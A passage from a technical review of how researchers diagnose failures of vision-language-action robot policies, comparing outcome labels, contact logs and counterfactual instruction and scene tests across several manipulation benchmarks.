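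| Tien-Smith and colleagues | One main mode per failed rollout | Wrong object, or right category but wrong instance |
| Rasouli and colleagues | Experts watch recordings | Semantic confusion |
| Yu and Qiu | One main mode by the stated rule, several in the counts | Possibly state mismatch |
| Zhang, Qi and Zheng | One label per failure, for the earliest error | Instruction adherence, perception misalignment or language grounding gap |

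### What the percentages count

Zhang, Qi and Zheng replayed the robot's logs alongside video from several cameras and labeled 180 failures. When several things went wrong in one trial, they labeled the first error that led to the failure. Faulty grasps made up 32%, badly timed releases 18%, and drifting movements 15%. Another 10% were failures to follow the instruction, a class that includes choosing the wrong object. Perception misalignment accounted for 9%, language grounding gaps for 6%, and poor timing between planning and movement for 6%.

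Each failed trial gets only one label, so the 9% can't be read as the share of failures that perception errors caused. Suppose a policy misperceives the color of a mug and lifts the blue one. The annotator can label the trial by what the robot did, as a failure to follow the instruction, or by what happened inside the policy, as a perception misalignment. The three categories that could contain a wrong mug are also small, at about 18, 16 and 11 trials, so slightly different labeling habits could reverse their order.

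Faulty grasps are the category that looks most like control error, but they also include an unknown number of perception errors. Zhang, Qi and Zheng attribute many of these grasps to errors in estimating the object's position and to noise in the depth sensors. Rasouli and colleagues likewise found that wrong estimates of depth and position were a common cause of failed grasps. If a policy closes its gripper a centimeter to the left of an object because it registered the object there, it has made a perception error, even though the visible result is a poor grasp.

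Labeling the earliest error prevents annotators from blaming a late symptom, such as a dropped object, for a failure that began with a bad grasp. But the first error they can see is a movement. If the policy misread the scene before the arm started moving, the video contains no earlier event to label.

The 180 failures also come from four different policies. One of them, ACT, receives no written instruction and learns each task separately, so it cannot misread a command. A single percentage for all four does not show which policies made which errors. Zhang, Qi and Zheng conclude that most failures come from inaccurate positioning and timing rather than from misunderstanding. Their data support this well as an account of where movements first went visibly wrong, but less well as an account of causes, and they acknowledge that many scenes are hard to attribute to a single root cause.

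One of their examples is easier to interpret. A robot was asked to put a sponge in a pot but began the dish-cleaning task instead. The researchers attribute this to a habit from the training data. A goal error seems likely because the robot replaced one whole task with another that uses the same sponge, but the recording alone cannot show whether the policy detected the pot.

Yu and Qiu state that every failed trial has one main failure mode. The percentages for each policy should then add up to 100, but they add up to between 243 and 300, so many trials evidently received several labels. For π0.5, the figures are 91% unstable grasping, 91% repeated movements, 46% state mismatch and 14% imprecise alignment. In the block-sorting task, π0.5 failed 18 times out of 20. The counts include 18 unstable grasps, 17 cases of repeated movement and five state mismatches, but we can't tell from them how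 often the arm reached for a block of the wrong color.

Counting failures differently changes their ranking. Rasouli and colleagues mainly count each type of failure once per chore, even if it occurred in all ten attempts. By that count, failed grasps affect the most chores. When they count every attempt in which a failure occurred, doing steps in the wrong order overtakes collisions. The first method measures how many chores a problem affects, and the second measures how often it occurs. Both are valid, but readers comparing two papers need to know which method each paper used.

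The two SO-101 studies both tested π0.5 but give different overall impressions of how policies fail. Yu and Qiu concluded that unstable execution was the main source of failure. Tien-Smith and colleagues tested π0.5 and two other policies on unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects and descriptions. When the robot had to find an object by its place in a row, it chose the wrong object in 74 of 79 failures. When it had to find one by its state, such as open or upside-down, it chose the wrong one of two similar objects in 75 of 77 failures. The tasks explain much of the contrast, since the second study concentrates on choosing. The failure categories also contribute, because a study with no label for wrong choices cannot report that they dominate.

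### What a rater can see

All the human labels are based on the robot's behavior, not the policy's internal state. When a rater writes "misidentified the mug", the rater saw the robot take the wrong mug and inferred that it mistook that mug for the right one.

More raters would help with only part of this problem. The eight experts in the household study divided the recordings among themselves, and the study does not report how often two of them would have agreed. Zhang, Qi and Zheng had annotators check one another's work to refine the categories, but they report no agreement rate either. Independent ratings of the same recordings would reveal careless labels and vague definitions, but not the cause of a failure. Two raters who see the blue mug in the gripper will readily agree on "wrong object" and might also agree on "confused the colors", though neither has evidence of what the policy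 registered.

Someone labeling a single recording also can't tell whether the same failure would happen again. Rasouli and colleagues reran the policy from the household study with its published weights and random seeds, and its scores on three chores differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suspect the cause was tiny differences in lighting, shadows and the appearance of objects between simulator runs. A policy that narrowly favored one of two similar colors might choose differently on a rerun, but a strong preference for one mug or a consistent misperception should usually cause the same failure again.

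### Failures created on purpose

Researchers don't have to guess the cause of a failure if they create it themselves. Duan and colleagues did this with a program called FailGen, which alters successful demonstrations in a simulator. Each demonstration is a series of key gripper positions. To produce a wrong-object failure, the program attaches the positions meant for one object to another, so the gripper approaches the wrong object in the same way. With changes like this, the researchers produced about 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 simulated tasks.

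Each of these failures is known to have been caused by an edited script, and no policy looked at the scene or chose an object. The images look equally like the failures of a policy with a wrong goal and those of a policy that mixed up two cups. A model trained on them can learn to recognize that the object does not match the instruction, but it has no examples of why a real policy would make that mistake.

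Pacaud and colleagues used a similar method in simulation, but image-editing software still produces physically implausible results, so for recordings of real robots they changed the instructions and left the videos as they were. A video of a robot correctly lifting a blue mug becomes a failure when the accompanying text asks for the red one. The robot pursued the goal it was given, perceived the scene correctly and moved well. The failure label is still correct, but it records only whether the outcome matches the text, so it isn't suitable evidence of a goal error or a perception error.

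The researchers also checked whether their artificial failures resembled natural ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labeled three failures per task by hand, and found a similar mix of types. This is good evidence that the detector trains on realistic outcomes, but not that those outcomes had realistic causes, because the comparison sorted both artificial and natural failures into the same outcome categories.

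The detector, also called Guardian, correctly judged whether a robot had completed a step in 86%, 77% and 85% of cases on three sets of real-world recordings. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and this can read like a diagnosis, but the accuracy figures measure only the verdict. A detector that correctly reported that the robot failed to fetch the red mug would get the same score even if it gave the wrong reason.

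### The trouble with "grounding"

Many failure reports use the word "grounding", which hides much of the ambiguity between perception errors and goal errors. If grounding means matching words to things in the image, a policy needs three abilities to ground "the red mug". It must register that one of the mugs is red, connect the word "red" with that color, and use that match to direct the arm. A failure of the first ability is a perception error, and a failure of the second or third is a goal error. Researchers can call any of these failures a "grounding error".

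Tien-Smith and colleagues define spatial grounding as the ability to map language about the current scene to a suitable target, a desired arrangement of objects or a decision not to act. This definition is sensible for a benchmark because it covers everything a user would want from the robot, but it is too broad for diagnosing failures because it includes everything from seeing the scene to deciding on a goal. Zhang, Qi and Zheng refer to grounding in three places. They count errors of "visual grounding" as perception misalignment and misread expressions as language grounding gaps, and they attribute failures to follow instructions to "limited multimodal grounding".

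In some of the real-robot tests in *APT*, for example, other objects tightly surrounded the target. When the target was an object missing from the robot's training, π0.5 succeeded in only four of ten trials. The paper notes that it often matched the instruction to the wrong object when colors were similar, for instance misidentifying an eggplant as a grape. "Misidentifying" suggests a perception error, and the similar colors make one plausible. But *APT* generally attributes such failures to policies learning visual shortcuts and neglecting the instruction. A policy that treats "eggplant" as little more than "the purple one" could make the same mistake with perfect vision.

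A comparison in the same paper gives evidence about the source of failures that a label could not. The researchers trained two versions of their policy in simulation, and in both they blocked the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. In one version, they first trained the action expert on images and movements without instructions. That version succeeded with unfamiliar objects 74% of the time, against 58% for the other. A better image encoder is unlikely to explain the difference, because the backbone received the same treatment in both. The result suggests many failures arose later, when the action expert used the backbone's output. But these are success rates, so the improved version may have chosen objects better, grasped them better or both.

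### Asking again in plainer words

In addition to assigning labels, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias set up 120 of their difficult scenes again and replaced the spatial description with the object's name. For example, they asked for the crushed Coke can instead of the crushed soda can closest to a toy airplane. The object and the necessary movement stayed the same. Successes rose from 54 to 100 for π0.5, from 73 to 107 for the policy MolmoAct2, and from 50 to 98 for a version of GR00T N1.7.

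These results make the labels much more informative. Control errors cannot explain most of the gap, because the same arm could usually perform the same movement when the request was simpler. In scenes where the target was an object at a certain place in a row, π0.5 succeeded in all 20 trials with the plain instruction, so it could evidently recognize and grasp those objects. When it chose the wrong one after a request for, say, the third object from the left, it may have made a perception error by failing to register the order of the row, or a goal error by misreading the phrase or following a habit of going to certain positions.

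The same check is less informative about the cups. During training, the plain instructions for that task named only the kind of object, as in "Move a white cup into the bowl". If the test used the same wording, a success shows that the policy could pick up a white cup, but not that it could tell an upright cup from an upside-down one. Another result points toward a goal error. When the instruction described a state that no object on the table was in, all three policies started to act in all 20 trials. A policy that checked for the described state before moving should have stayed still at least sometimes, unless it regularly perceived a state that wasn't there.

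Staying still is just as hard to interpret. In the task where the robot had to leave a certain number of objects in a bowl, 148 of 150 failures on unfamiliar combinations were cases of "no action". A policy might stay still because it miscounted and treated the task as complete, or because it had no learned response to that request.

### The case for outcome labels

Outcome labels are still useful. Yu and Qiu focused on what they could observe because, in preliminary experiments, success on tasks involving colors or spatial relations did not prove that the policy understood them. Learned habits were sometimes enough to succeed. Labels such as "failed grasp" or "closed the gripper on a non-target object" avoid claims that the evidence cannot support. They require only a video and a clear definition, so another laboratory can apply them to its own robot or check them against published recordings.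 A simulator can assign some of them automatically by recording which object the gripper touches.

They also help developers compare policies. When the robot had to place one object in a given position relative to another, 32 of the 39 failures by π0.5 and MolmoAct2 involved the right object but the wrong final arrangement. GR00T N1.7 failed in more varied ways. A developer working on π0.5 or MolmoAct2 would know to look at placement first, even without a theory about the network.

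Knowing the outcome may be enough to recover from a failure. A robot that can detect the wrong mug in its gripper can put it down and try again. Duan and colleagues passed their model's explanations to three systems that use language models to write rewards, plan tasks or check individual steps. Success rates were on average 21.4% higher than with feedback from GPT-4 models. But whether a second attempt helps an end-to-end policy depends on the cause of the failure. A retry may well succeed if the gripper slipped or two colors were hard to tell apart, but a policy that consistently favors the blue mug is likely to lift it again.

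Outcome labels become a problem when someone uses them to choose a repair. Zhang, Qi and Zheng recommend addressing failures in matching words to the scene with contrasting examples and demonstrations that have more varied wording and spatial relations. That is good advice if the policy misreads the word "red", but it would do little for a robot whose camera shows both mugs as gray.

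## Measurements that separate choosing an object from grasping it

A label such as "failed grasp" leaves out most of what happened in a rollout. Simulators and well-equipped robots can log much more, including the gripper's position at each moment, the object it touches first and how far that object moves. Researchers can use these logs to score target selection (which object the policy acts on) separately from whether the action succeeds.

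### The signature of a competent mistake

An engineer can recognize when a robot is competently pursuing a distractor, such as a blue mug. The gripper heads directly for the mug and holds it firmly. Over repeated requests, the arm chooses the mug more often than it would by chance.

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defines measurable criteria for a direct approach and a stable grasp in a simulated block-picking task. An approach is direct if the gripper comes within 12 cm of a block, has moved at least 3 cm closer to it since the start, and stays at least 2 cm closer to it than to any alternative for 0.2 seconds. A grasp is stable if both fingers of one hand press on the block and the block rises 2 cm, again for 0.2 seconds.

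Repeated choices of the same object should be compared with chance. A policy that picks at random among $k$ objects picks the same one in all of $n$ attempts with probability $k\cdot(1/k)^n=k^{1-n}$. With two mugs and five attempts, the probability is 1 in 16, so five identical choices are only mild evidence of a preference. With five objects instead of two, it is 1 in 625. The attempts should also differ slightly, for example in the arm's starting position, because near-identical attempts may be a single decision counted several times.

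The full signature is strong evidence against a control error. A policy heading for the red mug would have to miss by the right distance to reach another mug, with the fingers correctly aligned, and do so again on the next attempt. A badly calibrated arm could do this if its constant offset happened to match the gap between the mugs. Moving the mugs farther apart would test for this, because the offset would no longer match the gap.

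A goal error and a perception error can both send the arm to the blue mug along the same path, so the path alone doesn't show which one occurred. Repeating the trial doesn't help much, since a policy can confuse two colors as consistently as it can prefer one.

### Three scores for one grasp

Emukpere and colleagues designed their five-object picking study to separate grasping skill from the choice of object. A program that knew the exact position of every object generated the demonstrations, whereas the policies had to work from two camera views and the arm's own joint readings.

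The researchers varied how much the objects moved around between attempts. At the first three levels, each object had its own region of the table, measuring 4 by 6 cm, 8 by 12 cm or 12 by 16 cm. At the fourth level, any object could appear anywhere in a 35-by-50-cm area. They ran 100 attempts per condition and recorded three scores:

- Success: the arm is holding the named object at the end of the attempt.
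- Grasp-anything: the arm grasps at least one object, right or wrong, at any time.
- Reach: the gripper ends the attempt within 5 cm of the named object.

Every success includes a grasp, so grasp-anything minus success gives the number of failed attempts that included a grasp. If reach minus grasp-anything is positive, it gives the minimum number of attempts that ended near the right object without any grasp.

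| Policy and condition | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach | Failed attempts with a grasp | Minimum that ended near the target with no grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, small regions | 90 | 98 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| SmolVLA, medium regions | 37 | 48 | 93 | 11 | 45 |
| SmolVLA, large regions | 41 | 50 | 100 | 9 | 50 |
| SmolVLA, anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, familiar object-place pairings | 44 | 57 | 100 | 13 | 43 |
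| SmolVLA, new object-place pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 | 31 | 0 |
| π0.5, large regions | 10 | 11 | 60 | 1 | 49 |
| π0.5, anywhere on the table | 6 | 15 | 16 | 9 | 1 |

The number of failed attempts with a grasp is an upper limit on how many involved the wrong object. It may also include attempts in which the arm grasped the right object and then dropped it, because a grasp at any time counts toward grasp-anything, while success depends only on what the arm holds at the end. In one of the study's tests, with a single object on the table, SmolVLA grasped the object in 24 attempts but succeeded in 15, and the other nine cannot have been wrong-object grasps. With five objects, the difference was ten, so drops alone could account for nearly all of it.

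### How robust the skills are

The paper concludes that the policies keep their grasping skill but increasingly fail to choose the named object. The claim about grasping clearly holds for small regions, where SmolVLA grasped something in 98 attempts. The reach score of 100 is weaker evidence of correct choice than it seems, because the corner of a 4-by-6-cm region is only 3.6 cm from its center. An arm that had memorized where "apple" belongs could go to the center without looking and still count as having reached the apple.

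In the larger regions, the arm must also have used the camera images. If objects are spread evenly over a 12-by-16-cm region, an arm that always moved to the center would end within 5 cm of the object about 41% of the time, ignoring differences in height. SmolVLA did so 100% of the time. It could still have picked the region from the word alone, without recognizing the object in it.

The problems at these levels came after the robot chose an object. With medium regions, the gripper ended near the right object in 93 attempts, but the arm grasped anything in only 48. At least 45 attempts therefore reached the right place without grasping anything. This looks like a control problem, although a wrongly registered position would produce the same scores. The paper's discussion describes behavior at these levels as limited by execution, which fits the numbers better than the phrase "robust skills"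 in its title.

π0.5 shows the pattern more starkly. With large regions, it reached the named object in 60 attempts and grasped anything in 11, and at most one failed attempt can have included a wrong-object grasp. The researchers had trained only its action expert and kept the image encoder fixed, so the low scores may partly reflect that choice.

When objects could appear anywhere, SmolVLA grasped something in only 12 of 100 attempts, too few to call grasping a robust skill. Success rose from 2 to 15 when the researchers left just one object on the table, which they take as confirmation that target selection was the problem. But the gripper still ended within 5 cm of that object in only 38 attempts, so something other than choosing between objects must have caused most of the failures with one object.

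Adding a second object also did more damage than a wrong choice would explain. A policy that could find and grasp either object but picked between them at random should have reached the named one in 19 attempts, about half as many as before, and grasped something in 24, the same as before. Both scores fell to 4, so the arm was evidently not grasping the distractor competently. The researchers suggest that it was making a generic reach, which occasionally hits an object by accident when more of them are on the table. Consistent with this, the grasp-anything score rose again, to 12, with five objects.

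Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations left SmolVLA's scores at 1, 10 and 4 and improved π0.5 only slightly.

The clearest evidence of wrong choices comes from the test with new pairings of familiar objects and familiar places. SmolVLA grasped something in 31 of the 100 attempts but ended near the named object in only two. Dropping the named object probably doesn't explain most of the 31 grasps, because a dropped object would usually still be close to the gripper. The other 69 attempts included no grasp, so at most 31% of attempts could fit the pattern of a competent mistake. The study doesn't report whether the arm would choose the same wrong object again in the same scene.

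### Good intentions, poor execution

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came to almost the opposite conclusion, that policies usually pursue the right goal but fail to achieve it. (Irving Fang's group at New York University is separate from Yu Fang's, which removed familiar objects from LIBERO scenes.) The paper's test suite, INT-ACT, consists of 50 simulated tasks, most of which involve putting one object on another. Some introduce unfamiliar objects, some reword the instruction, and some add distractors. Each policy attempted every task 72 times, in 24 arrangements with three random seeds each.

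INT-ACT also has three scores. The intention is correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object in any frame of the rollout. A correct grasp means that the gripper grasps that object at any point, and success means that the robot completes the whole task. The researchers trained π0 further on BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations, and obtained these results:

| Tasks | Intention (%) | Correct grasp (%) | Success (%) | Grasps per 100 correct intentions |
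|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 | 79 |
| With distractors | 82.9 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 74 |
| With commonsense wording | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 | 51 |
| With both | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 44 |

Commonsense wording replaces the object's name with a description that requires some general knowledge to understand, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot. In the original tasks, π0 approached the right object almost every time but completed fewer than half the tasks. Irving Fang and colleagues call this the intention-action gap and find it in several other policies.

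Part of the gap is surely due to control errors. When the task was to put a small plate on a green cube, π0 came close to the plate in 89% of attempts but grasped it in only 14%. A plate's thin rim is hard to grip, and the scene contained little else that π0 could have confused with the plate.

But poor motor skill cannot account for the whole gap, because the wording of the instruction affected the grasp. In one comparison, the tasks stayed the same but the instructions described the object by its appearance, so that "eggplant" became "a purple object". Correct intentions fell only from 99.0% to 95.5%, while correct grasps fell from 77.5% to 56.3%. The object and the necessary movement were unchanged, as in the SO-101 tests with plainer instructions, so a lack of skill cannot explain the drop. Changing only the object on which the robot had to put things also shifted the grasp rate, by up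 to 40%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the scenes explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. INT-ACT's original tasks show only the object to pick up and the object to put it on, so a policy that moves toward the obvious thing to grasp will almost always have the correct intention. The Naver Labs study by Emukpere and colleagues put five graspable objects on the table. Each study got results like the other's when it changed how hard the choice was. When INT-ACT made the choice harder by combining distractors with commonsense wording, correct intentions dropped to 38.9%. When the Naver Labs study made it easier by giving each object its own region, SmolVLA reached the right object nearly every time and then often failed to grasp it.

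Training differs as well. SmolVLA was trained on a single skill with five objects, and in most conditions the object's name was enough to predict its region. BridgeV2 covers a much wider variety of household tasks, and the fine-tuned π0 had already been trained on other robot data. But a second version of π0, which started from the same vision-language model and learned robot movements from BridgeV2 alone, averaged 66.7% correct grasps, against 54.4% for the fine-tuned version. Their intention scores were closer, at 89.5% and 84.5%.

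The third reason is that the studies define an approach differently. The Naver Labs study uses the gripper's position at the end of the attempt. INT-ACT accepts an approach in any frame, so a policy can be credited with the correct intention when the gripper only passes the target. For example, if the target is a red mug that stands between the arm and a blue mug, a policy that was heading for the blue mug may be credited with intending to fetch the red one. A policy that lifts the blue mug and then carries it past the red one may get the same credit.

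This rule probably inflates the intention scores most in crowded scenes. But it cannot be the main reason for the gap, which was already wide in the original tasks, where there were no distractors. INT-ACT also includes a partial check in two case studies, which counted how often the robot moved the wrong object.

In one case study, the task was to put a carrot on a plate. Adding a distractor or rewording the instruction made little difference to the number of times the policies disturbed the wrong object, which stayed near zero. When the researchers asked for the "rabbit's favorite vegetables" with a toy rabbit on the table, the fine-tuned π0 in particular disturbed the wrong object much more often. In the other case study, an orange next to a box of orange juice misled every policy tested. A misread instruction seems the most natural explanation, since both distractors match a word in the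 request. The carrot results support it, because the policy had coped with distractors and with unusual wording separately. But nobody checked whether the policy registered the carrot correctly with the toy rabbit beside it.

### Recording what the robot moved

Li and colleagues avoid some of these ambiguities by recording physical contact. Their benchmark, ManipScope, has 48 simulated scenes for a two-armed robot, with requests such as picking up the smaller block or the mug next to the bowl. They tested 12 policies, all trained on RoboTwin 2.0, an existing set of tasks.

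In a study of 315 attempts, researchers defined selection as the robot's first contact with a force of at least 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-gram object. This measure also counts accidental touches. In 21 attempts, the robot touched a wrong object first and then succeeded, and in 15 of those the wrong object had moved less than 5 cm. The researchers therefore added a second measure, commitment, defined as the first candidate object to move at least 5 cm. In 210 attempts at the six pick-up tasks, robots committed to the right object but failed 39 times, and committed to a wrong object and failed 51 times. Control errors are more likely when the robot failed after committing to the right object.

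For 11 scenes with several candidate objects, the researchers sorted 9,587 failures by which objects had moved more than 5 cm. Only a distractor had moved in 38.4% of failures, both a distractor and the target in 46.1%, only the target in 3.0%, and neither in 12.4%. The group in which both moved is the largest but least informative, because the logs don't record which object moved first. It includes cases where the robot lifted the wrong block and knocked the right one, as well as cases where it bumped a distractor while fumbling with the target.

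The researchers reran ten of the policies and logged the gripper's state. They counted a grasp only if both fingers touched the object for at least three consecutive samples, the fingers had closed by at least a tenth of their range, and the object moved at least 2 cm with the gripper. By this standard, the robot grasped an object other than the target in 1,380 of 1,655 failed attempts (83%), but in only 43 of 745 successful ones. These logs give direct evidence of wrong-object grasps, whereas subtracting the success rate from the grasp-anything rate gives only an upper bound on how often they happen.

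The policies also had the skills they needed. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70% or more of attempts. The researchers replayed 100 starting arrangements for each policy, asking for each candidate object in turn. In 68% of the arrangements, the policy moved the same object first whatever the request. Choosing at random, regardless of the instruction, would produce this result in 33%. The policies followed every request in 3.9% of the arrangements, below the 16% expected from random choice.

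One of the policies, Motus, generates a short video of the future along with its movements, which gives another way to check which object it is aiming for. In 80 attempts at a task with colored blocks, 77 of the videos were clear enough to show where the arm was going. In all 77, the arm then touched the block shown in the video, and in 46 of them that was the wrong block. With a control error, the video would show the arm going to the right block, but the real arm would miss it.

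Together, these results come close to the full signature and make control errors an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that misperception remains a possible cause, but two of their findings make a goal error seem more likely. In the three training tasks they examined, most policies preferred the object that was always handled first in the demonstrations. Also, two policies that had learned from the same reported demonstrations as most of the others followed color requests in at least some arrangements, so the colors were evidently clear enough in the camera images. It is still unknown whether the policies that failed also detected those colors.

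The researchers also had a language model with image input pick the target while one of the policies, DM0.5, carried out the movement. They tested ten arrangements in each of three scenes. On its own, DM0.5 didn't follow every request in any arrangement. When the language model picked the targets, DM0.5 did so in seven, six and three arrangements in the respective scenes. It could therefore handle many of the objects it had failed to choose. The experiment doesn't show why DM0.5 had chosen badly, because having another model pick the target can make up for either poor recognition or a wrong goal.

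### Fluent movement without a goal

A robot that moves directly toward an object or location can misleadingly appear purposeful. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from six types of policy on LIBERO tasks. In one, the robot had to move a black bowl to a plate, but its gripper closed and missed the bowl. The arm then carried the empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as though the grasp had worked. In another rollout, the robot was told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but made a placing motion near a plate.

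In the first rollout, the policy continued toward the plate without the bowl. If its goal was to get the bowl onto the plate, it should have turned back. Its movement fits a memorized sequence better, in which the reach toward the plate follows the closing of the gripper. It may also have made a perception error and registered the bowl as being in its grasp. Someone who saw only the second half of the rollout might instead conclude that the policy was pursuing the plate.

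Delayed feedback also contributes to the problem, but it explains little of it. A policy does not react to new images until it has carried out its current chunk of movements, and longer chunks made recovery worse. In the benchmark's main tests, however, a chunk lasted 0.4 seconds, which is too short to explain a whole journey across the table.

These two examples were selected, but the benchmark has broader evidence on whether policies persist with a task. Liu and colleagues put policies back into 2,178 situations that followed real failures. In the easiest group, the failure had left the scene almost unchanged and the robot only had to try again. GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of the NVIDIA policy, completed 7.4% to 51.9% of these tasks, depending on the task set. So policies do sometimes resume a task after a failed grasp, which they would not do if they only replayed a fixed sequence of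 movements. But GR00T N1.5 succeeded far less often than it did from normal starting positions, where it completed 76% to 92% of tasks.

Even the full signature is therefore weak evidence that a policy is pursuing the blue mug. A memorized trajectory that ends at the mug's position would produce the same signature, unless someone moved the mug during the reach.

A measure of smoothness has the same weakness. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on MetaFine, a benchmark that scores the smoothness of each movement separately from its outcome. On a task that required turning part of an object in a given direction, one policy scored 0.90 for smoothness but succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

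### The right object, the wrong part

MetaFine also shows that target selection depends on how finely researchers define the target. Success rates for grasping an object often exceed 95% on ordinary benchmarks, according to Xu and colleagues. When they required the robot to grasp a particular part, such as the cap of a bottle, the best policy succeeded in 80% of attempts.

They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different part, such as the body of the bottle instead of the cap. All five VLAs they tested scored 0%. A log that recorded only which object the robot touched could have counted every firm grip on the cap as a correct selection, and researchers would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

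The new wording made the policies less likely to carry out the original action, with a drop of 31.2% for π0.5 and 34% for π0, but it did not redirect them to the right part. Xu and colleagues infer that the policies had learned to associate a whole instruction with a whole scene, without connecting the word "cap" to the cap, which would be a goal error. The score of zero could also have other causes. A policy may be unable to detect where the cap ends and the body begins, or it may never have learned to grip a bottle by its body, which is wider than its cap. Ruling out the last explanation would require showing that the same policy could grip the body after suitable practice.

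Dividing a task into stages can show more precisely where a failure occurs. In one MetaFine task, the robot had to pick up a peg, line it up with a hole and push it in. VLAs almost never succeeded. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, grasped the peg in 47% of attempts and aligned it in 19%, while another, π0.5, grasped it in 39% and never aligned it. Both policies had found the right object, so π0.5 seems to need better control.

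The researchers tested a different explanation by replacing π0.5's image encoder with one that preserves more local detail, while leaving the language model and the action expert, which generates movements, unchanged. Grasps rose to 67% and alignments to 32%. Since the action expert was the same, much of what looked like clumsiness must have come from poor information about where the peg and the hole were.

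## Tests that change the instruction or the scene

Swapping π0.5's image encoder altered the policy itself. An easier experiment leaves the policy unchanged and alters one factor in its input, such as a word in the instruction or the position of an object. If the arm's choice changes with the word, the instruction was influencing it. When an object is moved, the arm may follow it, which shows that the object influenced the choice, or return to the old position regardless of what is there, which shows that the position did. If the behavior stays the same, the altered factor had little influence in that scene.

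### Six tests on two mugs

Suppose the blue mug is on the left and the red mug on the right, and a robot asked for the red mug lifts the blue one. The table compares four simple explanations. In the goal error, the policy goes for the blue mug whatever the request. In the perception error, it mistakes each color for the other because they look alike in dim light. In the control error, it heads for the red mug, but a constant offset carries the gripper left by the distance between the mugs. The memorized trajectory takes the arm to the left-hand spot. The request is for the red mug unless otherwise noted in the row, and cells in a row that share a letter contain the same prediction.

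| Test | Goal error | Perception error | Control error | Memorized trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the blue mug | Lifts blue (a) | Lifts red | Misses, to the left of blue | Lifts blue (a) |
| Swap the mugs' positions | Lifts blue, on the right (a) | Lifts blue, on the right (a) | Misses, to the left of red | Lifts red, on the left |
| Remove the blue mug | Unclear: may take red or hesitate (a) | Unclear: may take red or hesitate (a) | Closes on air at the left-hand spot (b) | Closes on air at the left-hand spot (b) |
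| Light the red mug so that its color is obvious | Lifts blue (a) | Lifts red | Lifts blue (a) | Lifts blue (a) |
| Slide the blue mug away during the reach | Follows blue (a) | Follows blue (a) | Closes on air where blue stood (b) | Closes on air where blue stood (b) |
| Give no instruction | Lifts blue (a) | No firm prediction (b) | No firm prediction (b) | Lifts blue (a) |

The first two tests together distinguish all four explanations, which no single test can do. Asking for the blue mug identifies the perception error and the control error. Swapping the mugs then distinguishes the pull toward blue from the memorized trajectory. A policy that memorized the trajectory lifts the red mug after the swap, as asked, so success in this test can indicate a fault.

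Faults in real policies may be harder to tell apart. A policy that has learned the wrong goal "take the mug on the left" behaves like one with a memorized trajectory until someone removes the blue mug or slides it away. A policy that swaps the meanings of "red" and "blue" behaves like one that mistakes each color for the other, but better lighting should help only with the perception error.

### The same scene with a different request

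LIBERO normally tests policies on the tasks they were trained on. Fang and colleagues, who also removed familiar objects from LIBERO scenes, built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the scenes but changes the requests. Its 50 tasks ask for objects that had only been in the background, other objects in the scene, longer sequences with new targets, and objects the policies had not encountered in their LIBERO training. Each policy attempted every task 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the request. They recorded the same two measures for the task the policy had learned in that scene.

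| Policy | Touched the named object (%) | Completed the request (%) | Touched the familiar object (%) | Completed the familiar task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

When π0.5 touched the familiar object, it went on to complete the familiar task about 93% of the time. A gripper that had strayed off course would be unlikely to complete a different task, so control errors explain very few of these failures. When π0.5 touched the named object, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, perhaps because the requests called for movements it had not practiced. Control errors may explain more of the failures in this group.

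The researchers also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 attempts under each of three kinds of instruction. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. With no instruction, most were still around that object. With a new request, they spread over both the familiar object and the named one. A policy with a completely fixed goal or a single memorized trajectory would have produced the same map all three times. π0.5 evidently used the instruction, but the scene often led it to the familiar object anyway.

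On LIBERO's ordinary tasks, removing the instruction lowered average success from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. In the one set whose ten tasks all take place in the same scene, success without the instruction was only 10.0%, 10.2% and 3.4%. A policy that always carried out the same one of those tasks would succeed 10% of the time. In the other sets, the scene usually identifies the task, so a policy that has learned which task goes with each scene would be expected to succeed without an instruction.

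A policy that succeeds without an instruction may still follow one when it gets one, and a policy that needs an instruction to succeed may still not obey it. For example, π0 lost most of its success without language, but it touched the named object on LIBERO-CF about as rarely as π0.5 did.

A policy trained differently can do much better. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on simulated picking tasks in which each object was the target about equally often, then tested it in 100 fixed scenes, each with a target and five other kinds of object. The gripper reached the target in 74 scenes. When the instruction named a different visible object, the gripper reached that object in 72.

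The two scores add up to 146. A policy that chose the same object whatever the request could satisfy at most one of the two requests in each scene, so its scores could add up to no more than 100. This policy must therefore have reached the right object under both requests in at least 46 scenes. A fixed preference, a memorized place and a consistent mix-up of the two objects are all unlikely explanations for those scenes, although a gripper can sometimes come close to one object on its way to another.

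The same policy also grasped objects when the instruction named nothing in the scene. With an empty instruction, the word "object" in place of a name, or the name of something absent, it reached some object in 99 or 100 of the scenes and lifted one in 64 to 66. It had learned to use a name to choose a target, but not to hold off when it had no target. This resembles the unconditional grasping described earlier, except that here the policy has the goal "grasp something" and can also choose between objects. Someone who tested it only with empty instructions would have wrongly concluded that it ignored language.

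### Removing the pull of the familiar object

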